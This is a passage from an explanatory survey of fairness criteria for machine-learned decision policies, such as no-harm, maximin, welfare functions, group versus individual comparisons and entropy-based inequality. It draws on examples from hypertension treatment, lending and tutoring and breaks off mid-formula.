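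Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods level down by default, making better-off groups worse off, because these methods measure only the gap between groups. A hospital could equalise the share of cancers that a screening program finds in two groups by missing more cancers in the group it used to serve better. They object to losses that do not help the other group.

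As with the penalty in boosting, a policy can often reduce a fairness penalty in reinforcement learning by making the better-off worse off. One penalty in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) adds up the absolute differences between agents' rewards and between their estimated future returns. Lowering the higher figure reduces this penalty as much as raising the lower one.

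In Chen and Marrero's 2025 study, the clinical guidelines had the smallest average gap between groups of any policy, 1.05 QALYs, but also the lowest return for every group. Over ten years, the resilient, neutral and vulnerable groups got 5.41, 4.51 and 3.83 QALYs under the guidelines, while even the vulnerable group got 5.11 under the policy with no fairness penalty. The guideline figures are implausible as a description of real care, since patients with normal blood pressure are unlikely to lose almost half of ten years' health by following guidelines. Still, a designer who trusted the figures and looked only at the gap would choose the guidelines, and every group would get at least 1.28 fewer QALYs per person than under the policy with no fairness penalty.

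### Three ways to rule it out

The no-harm condition compares each group with how it would do under a baseline policy, π₀:

J_g(π) ≥ J_g(π₀) for every group g

Maximin ignores the baseline and makes the worst-off group's return as high as possible:

maximise min_g J_g(π)

The remaining approach is to maximise a welfare function, W(J₁, J₂, …), that counts every group's return but gives extra weight to the worse-off. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, describe two families of these functions. For G groups, the power mean is

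W_p = [ (J₁^p + J₂^p + … + J_G^p) / G ]^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

When p = 1, W_p is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to low returns, and as p falls towards minus infinity, W_p approaches the lowest return, which gives maximin. For returns of 8 and 6, W_p is 7 at p = 1, 6.93 at p = 0 (the geometric mean) and 6 at the maximin limit. The Gini welfare function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and takes a weighted average, with the largest weight on the lowest return.

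The table applies these rules to four alternatives to a current policy. The Gini function weights the lower return by 2/3 and the higher by 1/3.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Gap | Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.67 |
| W | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 5.50 |
| X | 8.5 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 6.97 |
| Y | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.2 | 6.87 |
| Z | 7.9 | 6.6 | 1.3 | 7.03 |

Exact return parity selects W, which harms both groups. The no-harm condition permits only X, even though X widens the gap. It rules out Z, which would shorten healthy life by about five weeks for each member of A and lengthen it by about seven months for each member of B. Maximin selects Y, and the Gini function selects Z.

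Maximin ranks returns of 8 and 6 no higher than returns of 6 and 6, so it allows group A's return to fall from 8 to 6 even when group B gains nothing. Leximin, a stricter version, breaks such ties by comparing the returns of the second-worst-off group, then the third, and so on. Cousins and colleagues raise a different worry, that maximin may lead a policy to serve only a group that is very hard to help, at everyone else's expense.

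Maximin also cannot make up for information missing from the data. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, trained models to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions from hospital records, including those of 212,140 patients in one database. Methods that aimed to improve results for the worst-served group rarely beat ordinary training for any group. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues suggest collecting more or better data instead. These were prediction models, but a treatment policy that learns from few records of a group has the same problem.

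A designer can also guarantee every group a minimum. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend "minimum rate constraints", such as a minimum share of cancers that must be detected in each group. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) sets a minimum average reward for each group. In its experiment, every group reached the minimum after a few rounds of training. As the minimum rose, the groups' rewards became more equal and the total reward fell.

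### Worse off than under which policy?

Whether a policy passes a no-harm test depends on the baseline. All of Chen and Marrero's learned policies benefit every group compared with the clinical guidelines, but every policy with a fairness penalty makes the resilient group worse off than the unpenalised policy does. Their later boosting method uses the unpenalised policy as its baseline and leaves the best-off patient's policy unchanged.

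Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, combine a baseline with maximin. They work with prediction, but their measure translates directly to returns:

ρ_g = [J_g(π) − J_g(π₀)] / [J_g* − J_g(π₀)]

Here J_g* is the best return that group g could get from any available policy, so ρ_g is the share of its possible gain over the baseline that the group receives. The chosen policy is the one that makes the smallest ρ_g as large as possible. The baseline gives every group a share of 0, so if that policy is available, the chosen policy cannot leave any group worse off than under the baseline.

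Han and colleagues tested the idea by predicting the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age. An older method, which minimises the largest shortfall from any group's best result, gave non-white workers 82% of their possible gain in accuracy over the baseline but left white workers worse off than the baseline, at −74%. The new method gave both groups 57% of their possible gain.

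For the blood pressure policies, this rule would select λ = 0.25 if the guidelines are the baseline and J_g* is each group's best return in the study. The resilient group would get 83% of its possible gain, the neutral group 90% and the vulnerable group 73%. Maximizing average return would select λ = 0, and maximin would select λ = 0.75.

### Profit, qualification and equality in one reward

Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, try to prevent harm through the reward itself. They use the example of a bank that lends repeatedly to two groups. Each group has a "qualification", such as a credit score, which they treat as the group's own interest. After each decision the program receives

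R = λ_D R_D + λ_Q R_Q + λ_F R_F

R_D is the bank's profit, and R_Q is the sum of the two groups' qualifications. R_F is 1 plus the reduction in the gap between the groups' accumulated qualifications, so it falls below 1 when the gap grows. The designer chooses the weights λ, and an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise R. The baseline for harm is the policy that maximises profit alone.

Their main theorem says that the disadvantaged group suffers no harm if λ_Q = λ_F. Apart from a constant, the last two signals add up over an episode to

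λ_Q (Y_A + Y_B) − λ_F |Y_A − Y_B|

where Y_A and Y_B are the groups' total qualifications. With equal weights, subtracting the gap from the sum leaves twice the lower total. For totals of 8 and 6, for example, 14 − 2 = 12. No policy can earn more profit than the baseline, so another policy can match or beat the baseline's total reward only if the lower total does not fall. If the groups are equal under the baseline, the same argument protects both of them.

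The protection no longer holds if equality has the larger weight. If λ_Q = 1 and λ_F = 1.2, lowering the groups' totals from 8 and 6 to 5.9 each loses 2.2 on qualification and gains 2.4 on equality, so the program may harm both groups. Blandin and Kash prove only that at least one group is not harmed when λ_Q is the larger weight.

Even equal weights do not protect the advantaged group. In this example all three weights are 1.

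| Policy | Bank's profit | Group A | Group B | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising | 1.00 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 13.00 |
| Alternative 1 | 0.85 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 13.05 |
| Alternative 2 | 0.90 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 13.10 |

The program chooses alternative 2, under which A loses 1.9 and B gains 0.1. Alternative 1 helps B just as much without harming A, but A's lead adds nothing to the reward, so the program chooses alternative 2 for its slightly higher profit. Blandin and Kash note that any loss to the advantaged group comes with a gain for the disadvantaged group. That is true here, but B's gain did not require A's loss.

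The proof also equates the average gap between the groups with the gap between their averages. Suppose the profit-maximising policy gives A 11 and B 0 in half of all runs, and A 0 and B 10 in the other half. The groups average 5.5 and 5, but the gap within a run averages 10.5. On the two group signals, the groups' total minus the gap, this policy scores 10.5 − 10.5 = 0. A policy that always gives both groups 1 scores 2 − 0 = 2, so the program may select it even though both groups are worse off on average. The theorem is more likely to hold when the qualifications are averages over large groups, because these vary less by chance.

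In Blandin and Kash's experiments, one applicant from each group has a credit score of 0, 1 or 2, and a bank with limited cash makes two lending decisions. In the first of three scenarios, disadvantaged applicants' scores fall even when they repay, because repaying exhausts their finances. In the second, the profit-maximising policy already treats the groups equally. In the third, scores also change when people do not borrow, in ways that favour the advantaged group.

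They compared their method with a version of Wen and colleagues' constraint that requires the two groups to have nearly equal average scores among applicants who start out qualified. The constraint lowered both groups' scores in all three scenarios. In the first, it also failed to reduce the overall gap because it did not cover unqualified applicants. With all three weights equal to 1, their method raised both groups' scores in every scenario and reduced profit slightly.

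They also report that their method beat maximin, but this comparison is less convincing. In the scenario with equal groups, the policy they called maximin left both groups' scores at the baseline, while the policy with equal weights raised both. A true maximin policy would do at least as well for the worst-off group as any other available policy. They computed theirs by setting the weight on profit to zero, which is equivalent to maximin only when there is no discounting or random variation, and the experiments had both.

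### Why the best policy depends on where people start

Cousins and colleagues give each group its own reward and look for the policy with the highest welfare, W. If the transition probabilities are known, they set up the problem as Wen and colleagues do, but maximise W instead of maximising the bank's profit under a fairness constraint. Because the power mean and the Gini function are both concave, standard optimisation methods can solve the problem efficiently.

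In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every starting state. This is no longer true when the goal is welfare. Consider a policy that can benefit one of two groups by 1 unit each year, with a discount factor of 0.9. Before these decisions begin, group A receives a one-off benefit of 3. The later years are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 units in total. If A gets a share p of them, the returns are equal when

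3 + 9p = 9(1 − p)

so p = 1/3 and each group gets 6. If B had received the early benefit instead, A's share would be 2/3, and if neither had, it would be 1/2. The state in which the policy makes its yearly choice is the same in all three cases. If A's head start were worth more than 9, maximin would give B everything from then on.

A program that planned afresh from the current state would ignore the head start and split the years equally, leaving A with 7.5 and B with 4.5. If a program instead kept compensating B for the head start indefinitely, then ten years on a member of A looking only at the future could complain that B would get two thirds of everything still to come. Cousins and colleagues do not settle how long a policy should go on compensating. Nobody can tell whether a single decision was fair by looking at it alone, because its fairness depends on the policy's probabilities and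 on where people started.

A welfare objective also changes what a program needs to learn. Suppose one treatment gives group A a reward of 1 and group B a reward of 0, a second does the reverse, and a third gives each group 2/3. Maximin, which maximizes the reward of the worse-off group, selects the third, since mixing the first two equally gives each group only 1/2. But if each group explored only in its own interest, both might try the third treatment too rarely to learn its value.

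Cousins and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm, E4, that explores on behalf of all groups. At each step it either tries an action to gain information or outputs a policy. They prove that, with high probability, every policy it outputs achieves welfare within ε of the highest possible and the number of exploratory actions stays below a limit. This limit grows roughly with the cube of 1/ε, so halving ε raises it about eightfold. They warn that exploratory actions may harm some groups unfairly.

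### Equal utilities or the best minimum

Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, compare an egalitarian criterion with maximin, which they call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. They separate the interests of the decision-maker, the people it decides about, and a social planner who judges how the groups fare. If U_s is the average utility of group s, the planner wants to

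minimise Σ |U_s − U_s′| (egalitarian)

maximise min_s U_s (Rawlsian)

In data on German loan applicants, a lender with separate rules for each group could keep about 98% of its maximum utility under the Rawlsian criterion. To eliminate inequality under the egalitarian criterion, it had to accept less than 75%. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because only the egalitarian criterion has a fixed target, zero inequality. But the smaller loss under the Rawlsian criterion makes sense, because a repaid loan benefits both sides, so a lender can often raise the lowest utility without giving up much profit.

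Gupta and colleagues also asked when a decision-maker should randomise. Their randomised policies approve applicants with a probability that rises smoothly with their predicted chance of repaying, instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Randomising can help because it averages the results of fixed rules. Suppose one fixed rule gives a profit of 10 and a gap of 4, another gives 4 and 0, and a third gives 6 and 3. Tossing a coin between the first two gives an average profit of 7 and a gap of at most 2, which is better than the third rule on both counts. If the third rule gave a profit of 8 and a gap of 1, the coin toss would not improve on it.

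According to their analysis, randomising improves the egalitarian trade-off when the decision-maker gains much more from a good decision than it loses from a bad one. For the Rawlsian trade-off, the decision-maker's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group. They tested this on five datasets, scoring each type of policy from 0 to 1 on the range of trade-offs it offers. The table gives the results on held-out data for policies that use the same rule for every group.

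| Data | Egalitarian, fixed | Egalitarian, randomised | Rawlsian, fixed | Rawlsian, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated credit | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Simulated hiring | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| German credit | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Home Credit loans | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis patients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Randomising helped the egalitarian planner greatly in three datasets but hardly at all in the other two, including the only medical one. It made almost no difference to the Rawlsian planner, so on this evidence a hospital that adopts maximin has little reason to let chance decide who gets a treatment. However, all five datasets involve one decision per person, and in Cousins and colleagues' yearly example the maximin policy must randomise.

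### The egalitarian reply

An egalitarian can object that the no-harm condition treats people as entitled to the baseline. If the baseline reflects past injustice, the condition protects what people gained from that injustice. Cousins and colleagues make this criticism of methods that improve on a reference policy. They say this approach is reasonable in high-risk settings but "centers the status quo".

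*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a case where the baseline is suspect. Doctors grade knee arthritis on a scale that researchers developed in the 1960s with White British patients. In the United States, Black patients and poorer patients report more pain than others, and the grade explains only a small part of the difference. An algorithm trained on X-rays from a more diverse group of patients explained much more of it. Since the grade influences who is offered surgery, the algorithm could make more Black patients eligible.

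Grote and Keeling defend using such an algorithm even if it is less accurate for white patients, as long as the doctors' final decisions are fair. If places for surgery are limited, some white patients might also wait longer than they do now. Under a strict no-harm condition, that would be a reason to keep the old scale, however the scale came to favour white patients.

The no-harm condition has a more general problem when resources are scarce, because it preserves any existing division. If a clinic has one hour of counselling a week and has always given it to group A, giving any of it to group B harms A, so the condition forbids it. Maximin would split the hours equally if both groups benefited equally. Blandin and Kash accept that helping a disadvantaged group often requires some loss to the advantaged one.

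Giving B some of A's hours is redistribution, which Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection does not cover, because A's loss makes B's gain possible. A weaker condition would forbid a loss to one group only when that loss is unnecessary for another group's gain. It would allow the clinic to share its hours but would rule out the second lending alternative, because B could have gained as much without any loss to A.

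A strict egalitarian might still say that a smaller gap is worth having even if nobody gains. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider possible justifications for this view, including social change, and conclude that researchers who build fairness methods do not collect the evidence needed to support those justifications. The view is especially hard to defend for blood pressure treatment, where the groups do not compete for drugs.

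## Who counts as comparable

Whether a policy counts as fair can depend on which people are compared. Maximin, return parity and the no-harm condition all compare groups chosen in advance. Some groups come from law and custom, such as race and sex, some from doctors, such as patients at high risk of a stroke, and some from a program that clusters data. A designer can also do without groups and measure how similar each pair of people is.

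Suppose two racial groups, X and Y, have 100 members each. Under some policy, everyone at low risk of heart disease gets 32 QALYs and everyone at high risk gets 20, whatever their race.

| Group | Low risk (32 QALYs each) | High risk (20 QALYs each) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 people | 20 people | 29.6 |
| Y | 20 people | 80 people | 22.4 |

Within each risk group, the racial groups have the same return, but their overall returns differ by 7.2 QALYs. This gap equals the difference in their shares of low-risk members (0.6) times the difference in return between low-risk and high-risk people (12 QALYs).

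Grouping by race can also hide a gap. Suppose another policy gives low-risk people 26 QALYs in X and 32 in Y, and high-risk people 20 in X and 23 in Y. Both races average 24.8, so return parity holds exactly. Yet low-risk members of X get 6 fewer QALYs than low-risk members of Y, and high-risk members of X get 3 fewer than high-risk members of Y.

*A Survey on Optimization and Machine Learning-Based Fair Decision Making in Healthcare* (Chen and Marrero, 2024) defines demographic parity as equal average rewards for White patients and patients of colour across the whole population, but its example of a vaccine programme requires equal rewards only when other information, such as age, is the same. If that information includes risk, the policy in the table meets the example's requirement but not the definition.

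### The case for clinical groups

Chen and Marrero (2026) compare patients only within risk groups. They argue that it may be neither clinically nor ethically desirable to demand similar outcomes for a 45-year-old with mild hypertension and an 80-year-old with several diseases. The 80-year-old has fewer years left under any treatment, so equalising the two patients' returns would mean making the 45-year-old's much worse. Comparing the 80-year-old with other 80-year-olds who have similar illnesses is more useful, because a doctor is more likely to be able to correct a gap between them.

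American research on health disparities often takes the same approach. The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, defined a health care disparity as a difference in services between racial or ethnic groups that health status or clinical need does not justify. *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, a study of how promptly people get a dementia diagnosis, follows this definition and adjusts for age, gender, other illnesses, cognition and difficulty with daily activities to compare "clinically comparable groups". By this standard, there is no disparity between X and Y if people at the same risk get the same care.

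The result of such a comparison depends on which differences the researcher adjusts for. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* describes a study of Black and White patients after emergency surgery. The estimated disparity was much smaller after adjusting for the hospital and patients' characteristics than after adjusting for age and sex alone. This suggests that Black patients more often went to hospitals with worse results. Comparing patients within the same hospital leaves out that difference, so the smaller estimate does not make the larger disparity acceptable.

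### Whether to accept the difference in risk

How to judge the gap between X and Y depends partly on why so many members of Y are at high risk. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the measurements she has. It proves that treating people with similar measurements similarly is fair if the measurements are accurate, a worldview it calls "what you see is what you get". It also proves that giving groups similar decisions is non-discriminatory if the groups do not differ in the underlying qualities, a worldview it calls "we're all equal". But if the groups do differ, giving them similar decisions discriminates against the group that does better.

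Measurements can mislead even when they come from official records. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives an example in which members of one group are more likely to be arrested for the same crime, so their recorded reoffending rate is too high. Chen and Marrero point out in their survey that haemoglobin A1c, a standard indicator of diabetes, varies with sex and ethnicity, so two patients with the same reading may not be equally ill. In medicine, though, researchers can at least check a risk score against later heart attacks and strokes.

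Even an accurate risk score can reflect years of poor care. Friedler and colleagues allow for this with another reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ, but for reasons outside their members' control, so the decision should disregard the difference.

The best argument for accepting the difference is that a doctor has to treat the patient as she is now. A woman at high risk needs intensive treatment whether her risk comes from her genes or from decades without a doctor. Requiring equal averages may also harm some people without helping anyone. If no treatment can raise high-risk people above 20 QALYs, a policy that ignores race can equalise X and Y only by cutting everyone's return to 20. A policy that uses race would have to take 9 QALYs from each low-risk member of X, which would lower X's average to Y's 22.4 without benefiting anyone in Y.

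The best argument against comparing people within risk groups is that the comparison begins after much of the harm has happened. A health system could neglect group Y until most of its members were at high risk, then treat all high-risk patients alike and pass the test. *Health Disparities and Cancer* recounts that the Whitehall Study, which began in Britain in 1967, found higher mortality from disease in lower social classes. It also quotes the World Health Organization's definition of a health disparity as "the unfair and avoidable differences in health status". Under this definition, Y's higher risk is itself a disparity if better care or living conditions could have prevented it.

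Friedler and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to timing, drawing on the economist John Roemer. In Roemer's view, people should not suffer for the circumstances of their birth, but they are responsible for their own effort and choices. Two people who accept this can still disagree about the age at which society should equalize opportunity. A treatment policy raises a similar question about when to assign patients to groups. Chen and Marrero assign them once, from baseline features. If they reassigned patients every year, the comparison would miss any harm from earlier undertreatment.

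Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, split the gap in return between two groups by its source. Part comes from the states that the groups inherit, part from the policy's decisions and part from the environment. They call the environment's dynamics fair if the protected attribute has no direct effect on the reward or the next state. To test this for the reward, they calculate

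E[R(z₁, S(z₀), A(z₀))] − E[R(z₀)]

This is the average change in reward R if the attribute switched from z₀ to z₁ while the state S and action A stayed as they would have been under z₀. If it is not zero, the dynamics are unfair, and a policy that aims for equal long-term returns has to compensate the disadvantaged group. If the dynamics are fair, Deng and colleagues recommend minimizing differences in treatment.

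In the example of X and Y, people at the same risk do equally well. If they also get the same treatment, the whole gap of 7.2 QALYs is inherited. This does not settle who should repair the gap, but a policy can narrow it without using race if better treatment for high-risk people is available, since each extra QALY per high-risk person adds 0.8 to Y's average and 0.2 to X's. People who disagree about where Y's risk came from could still agree on that.

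### Race and sex in the hypertension groups

Both of Chen and Marrero's hypertension studies use k-means clustering. This algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until nothing changes. Schubert (2022) points out in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* that it always produces k groups, which can give a false impression of success.

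The clustering variables in Chen and Marrero's 2026 study include "demographic information", blood pressure and diabetes. Elsewhere the paper counts race, sex and smoking as demographics, so race and sex probably helped to determine who was compared with whom. Normally, though, similarity depends on non-sensitive features, according to *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026). *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) explains that if sensitive features were included, a difference in race could justify a difference in treatment.

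How much race affected the clusters depends on how Chen and Marrero scaled the variables, which they do not report. Suppose two patients differ by 20 mm Hg in blood pressure and differ in race, coded as 0 or 1. K-means uses squared distances, so blood pressure contributes 400 and race 1. But researchers often divide each variable by its standard deviation first. If the standard deviations are 15 mm Hg and 0.5, blood pressure contributes 1.8 and race 4. Schubert warns that k-means can work badly when variables have very different scales or are not continuous.

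In the 2025 study, Chen and Marrero clustered patients only on their ranking by predicted outcome, but the groups still differed in race and sex, as happens when predicted risk is correlated with both. That study's fairness penalty compares groups with each other, but the 2026 penalty does not. If the 2026 groups divide along similar lines, the penalty would miss the resulting racial gap. Chen and Marrero do not report the racial or sex composition of the 2026 groups.

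The argument about the 45-year-old and the 80-year-old does little to justify the 2026 groups, because everyone in that study was between 50 and 54. The groups are also oddly far apart. Without a fairness penalty, the worst-off low-risk patient was 3.12 QALYs ahead of the best-off intermediate-risk patient, and the worst-off intermediate-risk patient was 4.68 ahead of the best-off high-risk patient. If the program had divided patients along a continuous range of risk, people on either side of a boundary should have had similar returns. Variables with only two values, such as diabetes, race or sex, may have largely determined the groups, or the groups may reflect stages of disease. Chen and Marrero give "following a stroke" as an example of high risk, although their cohort excludes people who have had one.

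### What another number of groups would change

Chen and Marrero used the elbow method to choose three groups for the 2026 study. They plotted the total squared distance between people and their group's centre against the number of groups, and stopped where the curve bends. Schubert shows that similar curves appear even when the data contain no clusters. Suppose people are spread evenly along a single scale. If the total squared distance is 100 with one group, it is 25 with two, 11 with three, 6 with four and 4 with five. The curve flattens at around three groups, though the scale has no natural boundaries.

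Schubert recommends other criteria, such as the variance ratio criterion, which compares the spread between groups with the spread within them, but concludes that cluster analysis has no "optimal" solution. *Clustering methods and Bayesian inference for the analysis of the evolution* (2020) found that, in a clinical dataset on immune disorders, three, four or five groups were all acceptable by the elbow method, while four was slightly better than three by another criterion.

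The 2025 study gives no reason for using three groups. If patients rank in the same order under every treatment, their average ranks are evenly spaced, and k-means cuts the list into thirds. With 900 patients, patient 300 would be grouped with patient 1 but not with patient 301.

Changing the number of groups can change the measured gap without changing anyone's health. In the 2026 study, the largest gap within any group was 2.72 QALYs before boosting. If all the patients had been in one group, the gap would have been 32.35 − 17.06 = 15.29 QALYs. If each patient had been in a separate group, it would have been zero. Splitting a group can never widen the largest within-group gap, so a designer can make a policy look fairer by dividing people more finely.

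The number of groups also affects the target that boosting sets for each patient, which is the outcome of the best-off member of her group. With a single group, a high-risk patient's target would be 32.35 QALYs, which she could not reach. With many small groups, the best-off member of her group might do almost as badly as she does, and boosting would have little to correct. Chen and Marrero acknowledge that their method depends on the clustering, but their sensitivity analysis does not vary the number of groups.

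The paper also mentions that the clustering could include other illnesses or social determinants of health, but adding variables would not necessarily make the comparisons fairer. If income were included, the program might compare poor patients mainly with other poor patients and miss the effects of poverty, just as adjusting for the hospital can hide differences between hospitals.

### Groups among students

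In *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) used groups to choose a teaching policy for each student. Their data cover 1,288 students who used a tutoring program in an undergraduate probability course over six semesters. The policy determines whether a student solves the next problem alone, studies a worked solution or shares the work with the program.

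The researchers collected no demographic data or course grades. They clustered students on 117 features of their first interactions with the program, such as the number of hints they requested. They chose the number of groups using the silhouette score, which compares each student's distance from their own group with their distance from the nearest other group. The table gives each group's average learning gain, an adjusted measure of improvement between two exams, under the policy the lecturers designed.

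| Group | Students, first five semesters | Students, sixth semester | Average learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 345 | 30 | 1.9 |
| K2 | 678 | 92 | 0.7 |
| K3 | 101 | 12 | −0.5 |
| K4 | 24 | 6 | −1.5 |

Students in K3 rushed from question to question. Those in K4 overused hints and still made many more mistakes. K4 contained 2% of students in the first five semesters and 4% in the sixth, so leaving it out would raise the average gain only from 0.91 to 0.96.

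In the sixth semester, members of K4 had an average gain of 31.7 under the policy that Gao and colleagues' method selected, compared with −19.9 under the policy that the best existing methods selected. These figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 31.7 gain runs from 10.1 to 53.3, and the program assigned four policies at random, so on average only one or two of the six students got each policy. The reported confidence intervals for the earlier averages of K3 and K4 must also contain errors, since they do not include those averages.

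Gao and colleagues suggest that their method could make teaching fairer by identifying small groups that need more help. It can do this without knowing anyone's race or sex, but without that information nobody can tell whether K4 contains a disproportionate number of women or ethnic minority students. The grouping is useful because the researchers compared results between groups and looked for a policy that suited each one. If they had compared students only within K4, they could have found that its members did about equally badly and concluded there was no problem.

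### Degrees of similarity

Chen and Marrero propose replacing their groups with continuous similarity weights. One way to do this is with the penalty

Σ w(i, j) · distance(Zᵢ, Zⱼ)

where Zᵢ and Zⱼ are the return distributions of patients i and j. The weight w is close to 1 for similar patients and close to 0 for very different ones. Ordinary groups are the special case in which w is 1 for patients in the same group and 0 for everyone else.

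Suppose three patients have a 9.9%, 10.1% and 30% risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. If the boundary between groups is 10%, the policy must treat the second patient like the third but need not treat the second like the first. If pairs are instead weighted by e^(−difference/5), with the difference in percentage points, the weight is 0.96 for the first two patients and 0.02 for the last two. The designer still has to choose the 5, which has a similar role to the number of groups. With a very small value, the penalty would cover almost no pairs of patients, and with a very large one, it would cover all of them.

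A designer can also set a limit on differences in outcome. *FairExpand* (2025) states individual fairness in a form that includes a constant L:

D′(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L · D(x, y)

Here D measures how different two people are and D′ how different their results are. Suppose D is the difference in ten-year risk in percentage points and D′ the difference in average return. If L = 0.1, the average returns of two patients whose risks are 20 points apart can differ by at most 2 QALYs. Unlike grouping, this condition also limits the differences between very dissimilar people. If the high-risk people in X and Y had a risk 30 points higher than the low-risk people, the difference of 12 QALYs between them would be acceptable only if L were at least 0.4, a value the designer would have to defend.

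*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) presents a method for learning the distance D from people's answers to questions that compare three individuals, such as whether patient A is more like patient B or patient C. The method treats the answers as probabilistic, so they don't need to be perfectly consistent.

People may disagree about what makes patients comparable. A cardiologist may say that two patients with the same risk are alike. Someone who blames one patient's risk on years of neglect may instead compare her with patients as healthy as she would have been without it. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that such assumptions matter more than whether a designer expresses them through a similarity measure or a group rule. A similarity measure could, for example, disregard any risk that the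 designer attributes to past disadvantage. If a member of Y had a risk of 15%, 5 points of which came from poor care, the designer would compare her return with those of people whose risk is 10%, though her doctor would still treat her for a risk of 15%.

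## Whether equality between groups reaches the people within them

Return parity compares only the groups' average returns, however a designer forms the groups, so a policy can close the gap between groups by widening the gaps within them.

Economists separate these two kinds of inequality when they study incomes. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, apply the same technique to algorithms. They assign each person i a benefit, bᵢ, and measure how unequal the benefits are with the generalised entropy index:

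E = 1/(nα(α − 1)) · Σ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

Here n is the number of people, μ is their average benefit and α is a constant that the researcher chooses. The index is 0 when everyone has the same benefit. Speicher and colleagues use α = 2 in their experiments, which makes the index equal to

E = Σ (bᵢ − μ)² / (2nμ²)

In their experiments, a person gets a benefit of 1 for a correct decision, 2 for a favourable decision she did not deserve and 0 if she deserved a favourable decision but did not get it. For a policy that makes repeated decisions, a designer could use each person's average return as the benefit, as long as no return is negative.

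### Splitting inequality into two parts

For any division of people into groups, the index is the sum of a within-group part and a between-group part:

E = Σ_g (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)^α E_g + 1/(nα(α − 1)) · Σ_g n_g [(μ_g/μ)^α − 1]

Group g has n_g members, an average benefit of μ_g and an index of E_g among its members. The between-group part, on the right, is what the index would be if everyone got their group's average benefit.

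In the four-person example, A1 and A2 get 9 and 7 QALYs, and B1 and B2 get 6 each. The overall average is 7, so the squared differences from it are 4, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 6. Since 2nμ² = 2 × 4 × 49 = 392, the index is 6/392. If each person's return is replaced with their group's average, the returns become 8, 8, 6 and 6, and the index falls to 4/392. The remaining 2/392 is inequality within group A.

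The table compares this policy with two that satisfy return parity exactly.

| Policy | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 4/392 | 2/392 | 6/392 |
| Uneven parity | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 18/392 | 18/392 |
| Even parity | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 2/392 | 2/392 |

Uneven parity removes the gap between the groups but triples total inequality. A2 loses 3 QALYs, one of which goes to A1, who was already the best off. Even parity closes the same gap by taking one QALY from each member of A. The returns add up to 28 either way, so maximising total return subject to return parity does not determine who in group A bears the loss.

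If not even parity is available, perhaps because no combination of treatments produces it, a designer has to choose between the smallest gap between groups and the least inequality overall. Speicher and colleagues prove a general version of this. Compared with the available policy that has the least total inequality, any policy with a smaller between-group part must have more inequality within groups and more in total. Because the comparison is with the least unequal policy, not the one in use, the theorem does not imply that adding a group constraint to an ordinary learning program always makes individuals less equal.

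In practice, reducing inequality between groups can increase inequality within them. Speicher and colleagues trained programs on records of 5,786 criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset to predict who would reoffend. As they gradually tightened a constraint that makes white and non-white defendants equally likely to be wrongly labelled as future offenders, inequality among white defendants rose almost continuously, and total inequality rose over part of the range. Differences between groups were a small part of total inequality to begin with. When the researchers varied how many defendants one program classified as low-risk, total inequality reached about 0.6, but the part between groups defined by race and sex never exceeded about 0.01.

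The index has two limits as a measure of fairness in medicine. It depends only on ratios, so halving everyone's healthy life would leave it unchanged. It also counts differences that no treatment could remove, such as those between a healthy patient and one with advanced disease. A designer who could estimate the best return each patient could attain could avoid the second problem by measuring the patient's actual return as a share of it.

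### Keeping people in the same order

The index also doesn't depend on which person gets which return, so it would not change if A1 and A2 swapped returns, although A1 would have good reason to object. *Within-Group Fairness* (Kim, Yu and Kim, 2023) addresses this kind of complaint with an example of two women who apply to a college. A program with no fairness rule accepts the woman it rates higher and rejects the other. After the program is retrained to treat men and women more equally, it reverses both decisions, so the woman with the higher original rating loses her place because of a rule meant to help women.

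To detect such swaps, Kim and colleagues compare the constrained program's decisions with those of the unconstrained one. In each group g, let u_g be the share of people whose decision changes from no to yes, and v_g the share whose decision changes from yes to no. They require

max_g min(u_g, v_g) < δ

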